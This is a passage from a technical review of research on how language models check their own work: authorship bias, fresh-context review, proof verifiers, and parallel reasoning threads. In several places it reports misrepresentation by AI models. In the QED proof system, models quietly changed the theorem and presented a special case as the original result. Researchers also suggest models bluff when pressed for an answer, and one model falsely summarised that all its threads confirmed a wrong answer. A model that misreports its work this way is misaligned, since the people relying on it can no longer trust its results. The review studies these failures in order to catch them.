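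The account of "Wait" has problems too. In the theory, a correcting word works if it disturbs the model's state by more than (1 − r)/(1 + r). This threshold is positive only when r is below 1, where the theory predicts no blind spot. Petrova and Vejsiu use such a value, 0.95, to reproduce the effect of "Wait". In their proof, they also derive that the disturbance must be smaller than the threshold, then conclude that it must be larger. The pattern in their measurements may be real, but Tsui's explanation from training data would also account for it.

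### The author or the argument

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the authorship mark further in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They planted a false claim in a model's own reasoning, repeated it word for word in a message labelled as coming from the user, a tool or a memory store, and asked the model to audit its reasoning. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels significantly increased the share of runs in which the model explicitly rejected the claim. The best label for each combination raised that share by between 23 and 93 percentage points.

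With Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics problems, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning added only 7 points, whereas repeating it as a memory added 53, so repetition alone could not explain the effect. Telling the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors made it less likely to reject the claim. Each setting had only 30 problems, so the exact figures are uncertain, but many of the differences are too large to be due to chance.

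The extra rejections did not make final answers significantly more accurate, because the models often worked out the right value without mentioning the wrong one. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same behaviour in reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. When researchers planted an error in the models' reasoning on school mathematics problems, the models gave the right answer without explicitly correcting the error in 55% to 78% of cases. Silent correction is enough when a model only has to answer a question, but a reviewer also has to report the error.

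Two other experiments had conflicting results on whether authorship matters. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models were more likely to stick to a first answer when they could see it, but only if it was their own. When the researchers told a model that the first answer had come from another model, it changed its mind 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, a difference that was not significant.

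Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, found that a model's earlier answer influenced its later judgement whether the answer was presented as its own or someone else's, and that the label made little difference. Qwen3.5-27B answered multiple-choice questions and was then shown its reasoning and answer again, either as its own previous turn or as another participant's solution, followed by a note recommending a different answer. Under either label, seeing the earlier answer helped the model resist wrong advice when that answer was right, but also made it resist correction when the answer was wrong. A short note giving the right answer corrected 80% of the model's mistakes when it could not see the earlier work, but only 23% when it could.

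The two experiments used different models and tasks, which may be enough to explain the disagreement. Another possible reason is that Ni's main comparison replayed a worked solution, which can persuade a reader no matter who wrote it, whereas a bare answer gives little reason to accept it apart from who gave it. If that is part of the explanation, the fresh copy reading the report on the water mains is in the worse position, because it has four chapters of argument in front of it.

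### Irrelevant text and shorter reasoning

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, either alone or after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays. The models had not written the plays, and the plays had no bearing on the answers.

All five models reasoned less with Shakespeare's plays in their context. Qwen3.5-27B's average chain of thought shrank from 28,800 tokens to 16,400, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reasoned half as long, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by only 2.5 points. Replacing the plays with mathematical lemmas and proofs had much the same effect on the two models the researchers tested that way.

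Having any other material in the context seems to shorten the models' reasoning, even when there is little of it. The largest reduction, 74%, came when Gemini 3 Flash answered science questions after a single unrelated exchange, and its accuracy barely changed. For Qwen3.5-27B, a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened the reasoning by 18% on easier problems. More text shortened it further.

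The models mostly cut back on checking their answers. With Shakespeare in its context, an earlier model, Qwen3-32B, reached its first candidate answer 12% sooner but did 36% less reasoning after it. The researchers then took nearly finished chains of thought, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model rewrite the ending. The model ended its reasoning there 21% of the time when its context held only the problem, and 46% of the time when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text were added. With the irrelevant text, it also wrote "Wait" about half as often and rated its confidence higher, although the reasoning it rated was identical.

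A model that checks its work less is more likely to keep its first answer, so the effect of a long history can look like a bias toward earlier work even if the model has no such bias. However, Rodionov and colleagues used artificial distractions and did not test agents on long jobs, where much of the history is relevant.

### Other ways to reduce the bias

An organiser can remove the effect of an authorship mark without using a new copy. Chen and colleagues did so by repeating the claim under another label in the same conversation, and Tsui's one-word prompt achieved most of the same effect. But relabelling requires someone to know already which claim to relabel, whereas an organiser can give a fresh copy the whole report before anyone has found the error.

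Training can also help. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections. Its accuracy on school problems with an error in its own turn rose from 2% to 36%, and its blind spot across the three sets of problems fell by 76%. Zhang and colleagues trained NIS-8B, a model of similar size, on about 14,000 decisions like those in IBIS. It recognised 67% of failed searches when they appeared to be its own and 69% when they didn't. The comparison doesn't include the same model before training, so it doesn't show how much training reduced the gap.

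Reasoning models have already had much of this training, and the blind spot is small or absent in the ones Tsui tested. Some corrected their own errors slightly more often than a user's. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, relabelling made no significant difference to gpt-oss-20B, and DeepSeek-R1 rejected the false claim every time, whatever the label. These models date from 2025.

Inertia bias has been more persistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, had a gap of 31 points on IBIS. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the only 2026 model in that comparison, still had a gap of 14. Ni's experiment used a 2026 model but with its reasoning mode switched off. Only the shortening of reasoning has appeared in more than one reasoning model released in 2026 (Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B).

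Removing text also has its clearest advantage over other remedies against that effect. Rodionov and colleagues took chains of thought that Gemma 4 had written with Shakespeare in its context and added an instruction to check everything again. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% when the plays stayed and to 71.8% when the researchers removed them, close to the 72.7% the model achieved on the problems alone. Prompting gpt-oss-120b to use maximum effort lengthened its reasoning by 14%, but the reasoning was still only half as long as without the plays, and accuracy didn't improve. Training another model on examples with irrelevant text restored the length of its reasoning but not all of its accuracy.

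If the content of earlier work causes the bias, starting a fresh context is not enough. The organiser also has to keep the earlier answer out of it, so the copy would have to estimate the leakage itself before reading the report. Withholding the answer would also remove the protection Ni found, where seeing a sound earlier answer kept the model from accepting bad advice.

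## Review by a copy that has not seen the work being done

The simplest use of a fresh context is to review finished work. *Cross-Context Review*, by Song Tae-Eun, breaks this procedure into four steps. A user and a model first produce a document or code together. The user then copies out the final text and discards the conversation. A new session receives only that text and a standard set of review instructions. Finally, the user takes the findings to the original session or another new one and corrects the work.

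Song instructs the reviewer to check the facts, look for contradictions, consider whether the work would function in its intended setting and how readers could misunderstand it, and point out anything important that is missing. The reviewer lists each problem with its location, type and severity, and suggests a fix. The review takes little compute, because the reviewer reads about 5,000 tokens, whereas a drafting session often exceeds 50,000.

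It is harder to show that such a reviewer finds more errors than the original session would. In experiments so far, hiding the history from the reviewer has made little measurable difference to reviews of finished work. The clearer gains have come from other changes organisers tend to make at the same time, such as giving the reviewer a different task or different evidence to consult.

### What the reviewer may see

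An organiser can show the reviewer the result alone, the result and the original request, or everything, including the drafting conversation. This choice determines which errors the reviewer can notice. Suppose the town asked for costs over 30 years and the analyst's report covers only 20. A reviewer who has only the report can check the sums but can't know that the period is wrong. Suppose also that the town's engineer told the analyst during drafting that one pumping station would close next year, and the analyst forgot to include the closure. Only a reviewer who has read the conversation could be sure that this is an omission.

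Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, measured what a reviewer misses without the drafting conversation. The title refers to a Google method in which fresh agents review a software design without seeing how it came about. Farrag took 47 public design documents, planted nine defects in each, and scripted a drafting conversation for each one. A fresh reviewer detected 94.8% of the decisions missing from the documents when it received the conversation as its own earlier exchange. The same model detected 62.4% when it received only the document.

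The reviewer detected 87.5% of the defects visible in the document with the conversation and 88.4% without it. The conversation appeared as the reviewer's own, so a bias towards its own earlier text could have shown up here, but none did. However, Farrag aimed only to rule out a difference of more than 15 percentage points, so a modest bias could have gone undetected.

A reviewer most needs to see the original request when the writer may have answered a different question. The developers of QED, a system that writes mathematical proofs, found that models sometimes changed the problem they were given. A model might add an assumption or prove a special case, then present the result as the original theorem. The proof itself could be correct, so a verifier that saw only the proof would have no grounds to reject it. QED's verifier therefore also receives the original problem and compares it word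 by word with what the proof establishes.

### The Cross-Context Review experiment

Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces in Korean: ten short Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the model then planted five errors in each piece, 150 in total. For example, one program for counting business days treated Saturdays as working days.

The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. In one condition the original session reviewed its own work, and in another it did so a second time with its first review still in view. In the other two, a fresh session saw either the piece alone or the piece and the original request. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors. Song scored each review by its F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported errors that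 are real) and recall (the share of real errors that the reviewer reports).

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in run 1 | F1 in run 2 | F1 in run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, piece only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Same session, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 25.7% | 28.6% | excluded |
| Fresh session, piece and request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
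| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

No reviewer did well. The fresh session that saw only the piece reported an average of 4.5 problems per piece, of which 1.4 matched one of the five planted errors. It had the highest F1, but only its lead over the second same-session review is robust (p = 0.004, after adjusting for three comparisons). Its lead over the fresh reviewer with the request could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.057), and its lead over a single same-session review could easily be (p = 0.26).

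Even the robust result is limited, because it compares a fresh session's first review of the piece with the original session's second. It shows that asking the original session to look again produces a worse list of errors than one fresh review, but not how much a fresh review adds once the original session has already reviewed the piece.

### Why the first version claimed more

The table comes from a corrected version of the paper. The first version, from March 2026, reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Its significance tests used only run 1, in which the fresh session scored at least 12 points higher than in either later run. It also stated that the ranking was the same in all three runs, but the fresh session came first only in run 1.

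Song later re-examined the records and found that, in the third run of single same-session reviews, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song therefore could not confirm that they were the model's unedited output. The run's F1 of 19.4% was well below that of the other two runs of the same condition, so including it made same-session review look worse. The fresh session's lead is significant in all three comparisons with the run included, but in only one without it. The remaining same-model records also lack the model's raw output, and Song describes them as unverified rather than known to be clean.

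Other differences between the conditions make the scores hard to interpret. The fresh session with the highest score saw neither the history nor the request, so its small lead over the original session could come from hiding either one. The closest test of hiding only the history compares the two reviewers that saw the request. The original session scored 27.1% and the fresh one 23.8%, but Song did not test this difference for significance.

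Language is another confound. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which reuses the data, Song reports that 20 of the 30 fresh reviews in run 1 were in English, while reviews in the other conditions were mostly in Korean. The model may reason better in English, but the matching program searched for Korean keywords and may have given English reviews too little credit. The program also counted reports of real but unplanted defects as false, and it could count a finding as correct just because it pointed to the right line.

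The planted errors may also be a poor test of whether a writer defends its own mistakes. The model inserted them in separate sessions, so the drafting conversation presumably contained no arguments for them. The analyst, by contrast, chose her leakage figure herself and then based four chapters on it. An experiment using errors the writer had made and relied on might show a larger benefit from a fresh session.

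Song also checked whether the reviewers found the same errors. Of the planted errors that at least one review in a pair found, both reviews found about 60% on average when one was fresh and the other same-session, 52% when both were fresh, and 62% when both were same-session. If removing the history had revealed a new class of error, the overlap between the two kinds of review should have been lower than the overlap within each kind. Instead, a fresh reviewer mostly found the errors that the original session would have found.

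The effect of showing the request is also unclear. The fresh reviewer found 13% of missing-functionality errors with the request and 19% without it, although the request might be expected to help most with these errors. Song also withheld the request from three models made by other companies. F1 rose by 3.0 points for the weakest and 2.2 for the middle one, and fell by 0.2 for the strongest. Song suggests that a reviewer with no list of requirements to check has to judge the work on its merits. But these differences are untested, and the weakest model's gain shrinks to 0.9 points if crashed sessions count as reviews that found nothing.

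### Reviewing again after a fresh review

Human reviewers often ask the author questions and then read the work again. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), also by Song, tested whether this helps a model. It started from the first version's claim that fresh sessions beat a single same-session review. The correction doesn't affect its comparisons, which are all between fresh sessions.

A fresh session reviewed each of the same 30 pieces and wrote questions for the author. Another session, which had seen only the piece and the questions, answered them. A new reviewer then reviewed the piece, seeing either the piece alone, the piece and the questions, or the piece with both questions and answers, depending on the condition. The scores below count the findings from both rounds.

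| Rounds of review | Planted errors found, out of 5 | False findings | Repeated findings | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 37.6% |
| Two, the second with the questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 29.3% |
| Two, the second with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 30.3% |
| Two, the second with only the piece | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 26.3% |

The single review scores higher here than in the earlier experiment because Song had improved how the program matched Korean words. All three versions of a second round lowered F1 significantly. On average, a reviewer with the questions and answers found 0.37 more planted errors per piece and added 3.24 false findings. In one case, the first round found three real errors, and the second reported seven more problems, only one of which was real. The other six included matters of style and hypothetical edge cases.

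Song attributes this to "false positive pressure". A reviewer asked to find new errors will invent some when the ones it can recognise are already on the list. The first round had missed nearly half of the planted errors, but the second reviewer couldn't find most of them. Some of the supposed inventions may have been real defects that nobody had planted, although Song checked 20 borderline cases by hand and judged them all false.

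The questions and answers also caused a problem that Song calls review target drift. In a pilot, the second reviewer also had to check the author's answers. In one case, three of its four new findings were criticisms of the answers instead of the piece. Song then told reviewers to use the answers only for reference. The average number of false findings fell only from 11.4 to 10.5, so most of them had other causes.

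The independent second round probably scored lowest because it was the same reviewer doing the same job. The first review had produced about five false findings, and the second added 4.5 more. Most of the real errors the second found had already turned up in the first, so it contributed only 0.43 new ones. Pressure to find something new can't explain the low score, because the reviewer in the second round saw only the piece and couldn't have known that anyone had reviewed it before.

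Part of the low score also comes from how Song calculated precision. Repeated findings counted against the reviewers, and a reviewer who can't see the first list will repeat much of it. Going by the averages in the table, leaving out repeats would cut the independent round's deficit from about 11 points to about 6. Song also ran this condition only once, and the others three times.

Several fresh reviews are more useful if the organiser keeps only the findings on which they agree. Song took three separate single-round reviews and kept the findings that at least two of them reported, which raised F1 from 37.6% for one review to 39.3%. Pooling every finding from two fresh reviews had instead lowered F1 considerably. The gain from keeping agreed findings is small for three times the work, and Song did not report whether it was significant.

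### Verifiers in systems that write proofs

Mathematical proofs are harder to review because a single bad step can invalidate a long argument that looks convincing. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes seven ways in which models failed at research-level proofs, the first of which is "context contamination". When one session both wrote and checked a proof, it retained its strategy and tended to accept its own arguments, even when they contained errors.

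The team's earliest versions used the same model as prover and verifier, in separate calls, so the verifier never saw the prover's reasoning. The verifier still tended to reason the way the prover did and often missed subtle flaws, which led it to approve more incorrect proofs. An and colleagues don't give figures for these early versions, so it is unclear how much the separate calls helped.

The finished system still keeps the verifier's context separate, but gives the verifier much more specific work. A first stage compares the theorem with the original problem, checks that the proof is complete, looks up every citation, and tests whether the smaller claims together prove the main one. A second stage runs only if the proof passes the first, and goes through the argument step by step. The prover has to mark the hardest original steps and write them out in full, so the verifier can concentrate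 on them.

With these checks in place, the same model could reliably verify its own proofs. In runs where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was both prover and verifier, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and mathematicians in the relevant fields agreed with all 17 decisions. With only 17 acceptances, the false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 16%. These acceptances also don't measure how many sound proofs the verifier rejected.

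QED solved 5 of the 18 research projects that experts proposed. On two of those five, the team removed individual parts of the system to see what went wrong. Without the citation check, for example, one proof relied on a theorem found only in unpublished notes. The team did not test a verifier that could see the prover's history, so the final verifier's good record could be due more to the detailed checks than to the missing history.

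Google DeepMind reported a similar experience with Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes how a generator proposes a solution and a verifier judges it. If the solution needs minor fixes, it goes to a reviser, and if it has a critical flaw, the generator starts again. The agent can also give up and report failure.

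In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) say they separated the verifier because a model could then recognise flaws it had overlooked while writing. This worked when they showed it the finished solution without the thinking that had led to it and added well-chosen instructions. They suggest that the model may overlook these flaws at first because training rewards guessing or bluffing when it has to produce an answer, or because a long chain of thought acts as misleading support and makes a wrong solution seem more probable than it would on its own.

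How a review should be set up depends on which explanation is correct. If the model was bluffing because it had to produce an answer, a separate instruction to check the solution might be enough, even with the thinking still in view. If the thinking misleads the reviewer, the organiser has to remove it. Feng and colleagues don't settle which explanation is correct, but say that separating verification works in practice.

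Aletheia scored 93% on 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Luong and Mirrokni put Deep Think's best score at about 90%. On harder, doctoral-level exercises, Aletheia scored roughly 46% and Deep Think at most 38%. Aletheia returned an answer to fewer than 60% of these exercises, but more than 82% of those answers were correct. That makes it more useful to a mathematician with limited time to check solutions. However, Aletheia could also revise its work and start again, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the thinking from the verifier.

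### What a checker can gain besides a missing history

A fresh review usually changes the task as well as the context. One fresh session reviewed a draft of Song's *Cross-Context Review* and found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that contradicted the tables. A later fresh session focused on the references and found that 7 of the 15 entries had invented or incorrect author names. Neither session had seen the drafting, so the missing history can't explain why the second caught errors that the first had missed. The second probably caught them because its task was narrower.

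Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VERIHARNESS*, studied such advantages in a system where one model both does the work and checks it. Their tasks resemble office work, such as preparing a report or a spreadsheet from a folder of files. The model attempts each task ten times, and the checker compares the results. One run of the checker investigates claims the attempts disagree on, and another looks for errors in claims they all agree on. A third run, also starting fresh, reads both sets of findings and decides which attempt to use and what to correct.

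In the paper's example, two attempts to find a company's revenue for 2025 give 100 million dollars and one gives 120 million dollars. The first checker finds that the lower figure comes from a draft and the higher one from the final report that replaced it. The second checker looks at the currency, which nobody had disputed, and finds that the report is in euros.

Zhang and colleagues give four reasons why a model can catch its own earlier errors. Several attempts turn up alternatives that a single attempt may miss. The checker can concentrate on particular claims instead of producing a whole report. It can look up a source or repeat a calculation to test one doubtful claim. It can also use a library of written advice about common mistakes, which might tell it to check that a growth rate covers the years in its label.

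Their experiments on five sets of tasks allow a rough comparison of these advantages. The table gives the average scores of two models as the checker gains more resources.

| What the checker could use | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No checker, one attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Ten attempts, which it scored by reading them | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Ten attempts, source files and tools | 49.4 | 51.6 |
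| The same, with separate investigations and written advice | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| The same, with permission to correct the chosen attempt | 53.4 | 56.1 |

Reading ten attempts and picking the best helped little. Giving the checker access to the source files added a larger gain with Gemini and a gain of about the same size with Claude. The attempts became useful once the checker had a way to decide between them. On one set of tasks, choosing among Claude's ten attempts raised the score by 6.1 points where the attempts disagreed, but by only 0.6 where they all gave the same answer. Agreement was a poor guide to the truth, since 34% of the values on which all ten attempts agreed were wrong.

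The researchers also tested the full system with both investigations in one context, which lowered the score by 0.8 points with either model. Removing the written advice lowered it by 2.1 points with Gemini and 2.3 with Claude. The separation was meant to stop disputed claims from drawing attention away from the agreed ones, so even the 0.8-point drop is mainly evidence about attention rather than a writer's bias towards its own work.

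The gains also don't depend on hiding how the work was done. The checker starts in a fresh context, but it can open a file containing the full record of each attempt, including every action the model took. The fresh context means the work is no longer presented as the checker's own, which may itself help, as the IBIS experiments on search suggest. The checker can still use the history as evidence. If a copy of the analyst had the drafts, the repair logs and instructions to test the leakage figure, it could recalculate the figure from the logs and use the drafts to find where the original number came from.

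## Separate lines of reasoning on the same question

An organiser can have several copies work on the question separately, without seeing each other's work, instead of asking a copy to review a finished answer. If one copy starts badly, the others don't inherit its mistake. How much this helps depends on whether the copies start their reasoning differently and whether anyone can tell which answer is best.

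### Clones searching a ring

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Hong and Page (2004) modelled problem-solving as a search around a ring of possible solutions, each with a random value. A searcher checks points at a few fixed distances ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when no check finds one. Searchers differ only in which distances they check. In one set of simulations, teams of ten randomly chosen searchers reached an average value of 94.5 out of 100, while teams of the ten best individuals reached 92.6. The best individuals tended to check the same distances, so they got stuck at the same points.

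A smaller ring shows what happens when the searchers are identical. It has twelve points, numbered like a clock face:

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 20 | 35 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 45 | 70 | 40 | 25 | 55 | 90 | 10 |

Every clone looks at the next two points clockwise and moves to the one with the higher value if that value is above its current point's. A clone that starts at point 4 moves to 6 and then to 7, where it stops because 8 and 9 both have lower values. Clones that start at points 4 to 7 all end at point 7, which has a value of 70. Those that start at points 8 to 11 end at point 11, which has a value of 90, and the rest end at point 3, which has a value of 50.

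A clone that starts at a random point therefore scores 70 on average. Three clones that start at the same random point also average 70, because they all stop at the same peak. If the three start at separate random points and the team keeps the best result, the average rises to 83.3.

Hong and Page's searchers worked in relay, each starting where the last one had stopped. This helps a varied team because one searcher can often move on from a point where another is stuck. It doesn't help clones, since the second clone stops immediately. To gain from teamwork, clones need different starting points, and the team needs to know the value of each result. If it had to choose among the three results blindly, its average would fall back to 70.

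For a language model, the starting point is roughly the first few steps of its chain of thought. Sampling noise can make these steps differ between copies with identical contexts. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that some models reasoned very differently about the same question depending on whether the first word was, for example, "Let" or "To", with differences in the structure, length and accuracy of the reasoning.

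### How early a chain of reasoning commits itself

Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, use the term "tunnel vision" for a model's failure to escape a flawed start. They tested it on a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. After the model had attempted the 2024 AIME mathematics competition problems many times, they kept the first 0, 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 tokens of its failed attempts and had it continue from there 16 times. The more of the failed attempt they kept, the less often the model reached the right answer, even though it had plenty of room to change course.

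Some decline was inevitable, because failed attempts are more likely to have had bad starts. Suppose a model chooses a good method half the time and a poor one otherwise, and that the good method succeeds in 90% of cases and the poor one in 10%. Nine out of ten failures then began with the poor method, so a copy that continues from the first step of a failed attempt succeeds only 18% of the time, compared with 50% for a fresh copy that knows nothing of the attempt. Keeping more of the failed attempt can only lower the average further, until it reaches zero for a complete wrong answer. The rate of decline is therefore more informative than the fact that accuracy falls.

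*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the drop in larger models. For each model, the researchers took ten failed attempts at different AIME problems, kept the first 15%, and generated 16 continuations. Accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than when the model started afresh. The researchers called this the "prefix dominance trap" and found it in every model they tested, including QwQ-32B, which is about twenty times the size of the model in the ParaThinker test. With only ten problems per model, the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

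In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the step at which a chain of reasoning goes wrong. They gave a language model the correct answers and had it examine 484 failed solutions to mathematics problems. In 89% of them, it found an early wrong commitment, such as an unjustified assumption, that later reasoning never undid. The share was 93% for the smallest of the four models that wrote the solutions and 80% for the largest, gpt-oss-120b. Forty-four percent of these commitments came in the first fifth of the chain.

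The team then compared places to restart. The model gpt-oss-20b reached the right answer 17.5% of the time when it restarted from just before the wrong commitment, but only 6.7% of the time when it restarted from a later point where it had tried to check its work, with the commitment still in its context.

Chen and colleagues trained a small model to predict where a chain of reasoning had gone wrong and restart it there. This raised average accuracy on five sets of problems by 4.6 points for a model with 8 billion weights, but lowered it by 1.4 points for gpt-oss-120b, the strongest model. They suggest that accuracy fell because the predictions were imperfect and some restarts disrupted nearly correct reasoning.

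Other experiments suggest that models can recover well from a single bad step. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct chains of thought from nine reasoning models and disturbed one step, for example by adding a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models usually still reached the right answer, though some disturbances more than tripled the length of their reasoning. Larger models recovered more reliably, and early disturbances did more harm than late ones.

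This doesn't contradict the prefix results, because the test was easier. It used only problems that all the models had already solved, and the reasoning before the disturbance was sound. A false fact inserted by a researcher may also look out of place, while the start of a model's own failed attempt is more likely to contain an approach the model would use again.

How well a model recovers also depends on its training. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) inserted distracting reasoning into the work of 15 models. On questions they normally solved every time, OpenThinker-1.5B still succeeded 93% of the time, but the much larger LIMO-32B succeeded only 15% of the time. *BODHI* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, were better at backing out of dead ends in mazes than models trained by distillation, which teaches a model to imitate a stronger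 one. The ParaThinker test used a distilled model, which may have been unusually prone to tunnel vision. Developers can also train models to recover. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), models practised continuing from the beginnings of failed answers and became better at recovering from such starts.

### One long chain or several short ones

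If bad starts are hard to escape, it may be better to divide a fixed number of tokens among several short attempts than to use them all on one long one. Wen and colleagues compared the two approaches on AIME 2024, using distilled models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They combined the separate attempts by taking a majority vote on the answer.

| Method and token limit | Accuracy, 1.5 billion weights | Accuracy, 7 billion weights |
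|---|---|---|
| One chain, 16,000 | 26.1% | 51.9% |
| One chain, 32,000 | 28.3% | 55.5% |
| One chain, 128,000 | 27.4% | 52.7% |
| Vote over two chains, 16,000 each | 25.9% | 52.3% |
| Vote over four chains, 16,000 each | 32.9% | 60.6% |
| Vote over eight chains, 16,000 each | 41.0% | 68.8% |

Eight chains of up to 16,000 tokens have the same total limit as one chain of up to 128,000, and they did better by 14 and 16 points. But the eight chains may have used several times as many tokens. A single chain gained nothing when its limit rose from 32,000 to 128,000, probably because it had usually finished before reaching 32,000. The experiment shows that new attempts help more than a higher limit on a single attempt, but not that they would beat a single chain that used its full limit.

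*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) tested such a chain on competitive programming problems. A single thread, or line of reasoning, checked and revised its solution up to 16 times. It beat separate threads at every token budget, scoring about 0.49 against 0.45 at 160,000 tokens. Combining the two methods worked best, with up to 16 threads each revising their own work 16 times. Separate threads could therefore still improve results after revision had stopped helping. They also finished sooner because they could run at the same time.

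### Splitting and merging threads within one answer

A model can also learn to split its reasoning into threads while writing a single answer. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel-R1*, trained a model with 4 billion weights to do this on mathematics problems. The model reasons normally until it writes a marker that opens a parallel block, where several threads continue from that point. When they finish, the model writes a summary that draws on all of them and resumes its main line of reasoning. It can repeat this whenever another step seems to need it.

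In the isolated version of Parallel-R1, a mask inside the model prevents each thread from using anything in the others. A thread can still use the question and all the reasoning before the split. Each thread also has its own range of position numbers, which models use to track the order of tokens. The mask doesn't apply to the summary, so it can use every thread.

Isolation didn't improve the results. Two isolated versions averaged 47.1% and 46.8% on four sets of problems, while a version whose later threads could read the earlier ones averaged 48.9%. An ordinary model trained by reinforcement learning on the harder problems averaged 45.1%. However, the non-isolated version had an extra stage of reinforcement learning on easy problems. The same stage had made an isolated version much worse, so the comparison doesn't settle whether isolation itself was harmful.

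The threads also share any mistake the model made before splitting. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, give an example from their reproduction of Parallel-R1. The problem was to count the complex numbers z that satisfy z⁵ = z̄, where z̄ is the conjugate of z. The correct answer is 7, but the model made an algebra mistake before opening a parallel block, which led to 8. It repeated the mistake in both threads, then wrote in its summary that all paths had confirmed the answer.

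ParaThinker avoids this problem by starting every thread from the question. It opens each thread with a different token, which it has learned to associate with a separate line of reasoning. After the threads stop, the model reads them all and writes one answer. With eight threads, the smaller ParaThinker model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 41.0% for a majority vote by the original model. With the larger model, the two methods tied at 68.8%.

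### When separate threads take the same approach

Threads that can't see each other may still reason alike. Qian and colleagues collected 1,156 pairs of threads from their reproduction of Parallel-R1 and used GPT-5-mini to rate how similar the two threads in each pair were. It gave 62% of the pairs a score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Many threads were paraphrases of each other.

Qian and colleagues blame the model's training. Reinforcement learning rewarded only the final answer, so it strengthened whichever approach worked most often. Because all the threads come from the same model, they all moved towards that approach.

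Their remedy is to give the model a small extra reward when two threads begin with different tokens. They apply it in only two of every ten training steps, so that correctness remains the main goal. They had also tried rewarding differences in wording across whole threads, but this lowered the average score. Threads can differ in wording just by being longer or using synonyms.

With the new reward, the threads shared far fewer words, but average single-attempt accuracy on the four problem sets rose only from 45.4% to 46.4%. The gain was larger when just one of many attempts had to succeed. On AIME 2024, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 37.1% to 43.3%. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that two threads that begin with different words may still use the same method.

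Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OPE*, found a similar problem with entirely separate attempts. They had a distilled model with 7 billion weights try each question from a difficult mathematics competition 256 times. The chance that at least one attempt was right kept rising with the number of attempts, but the accuracy of a majority vote stopped improving after about 20 because the same few wrong answers kept getting more votes than the correct ones. By then, the effective number of answers was barely growing.

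Outline-Guided Path Exploration (OPE) assigns the threads different approaches in advance. One run writes four outlines for solving the problem, and each of four threads follows one. That run has all four outlines in its context, so it can deliberately make them differ, which isolated copies cannot do. Training alternates between improving the outlines and improving the threads' success in following them.

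After training, OPE raised the average accuracy of a four-way vote on six sets of problems from 36.6% to 40.5%. But the accuracy of a single thread chosen at random also rose, from 35.5% to 38.5%, so about three of the four points came from better individual threads and about one from combining them. OPE also produced more distinct answers, averaging 27.6 in 256 attempts compared with 23.5 for ordinary sampling. Before reinforcement learning, however, the outlines had made the vote slightly less accurate. Sending copies in different directions can lower accuracy if some of those directions are worse than the one the copies would have chosen themselves.

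### When the threads talk

One way to help threads that get stuck is to let them share their reasoning. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* proposes LeaP, a method in which each thread pauses at intervals to write a summary of up to 256 tokens and read a few summaries from other threads. With LeaP, a model with 14 billion weights lost 8 points of accuracy when it started from a failed attempt, compared with 20 points without it.

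LeaP made individual threads considerably more accurate but hardly improved the accuracy of the vote. The table shows averages over three mathematics competitions with 70 problems in total.

| Model size | Single thread, separate | Single thread, with summaries | Vote of 32, separate | Vote of 32, with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 23.6% | 25.7% | 36.7% | 35.6% |
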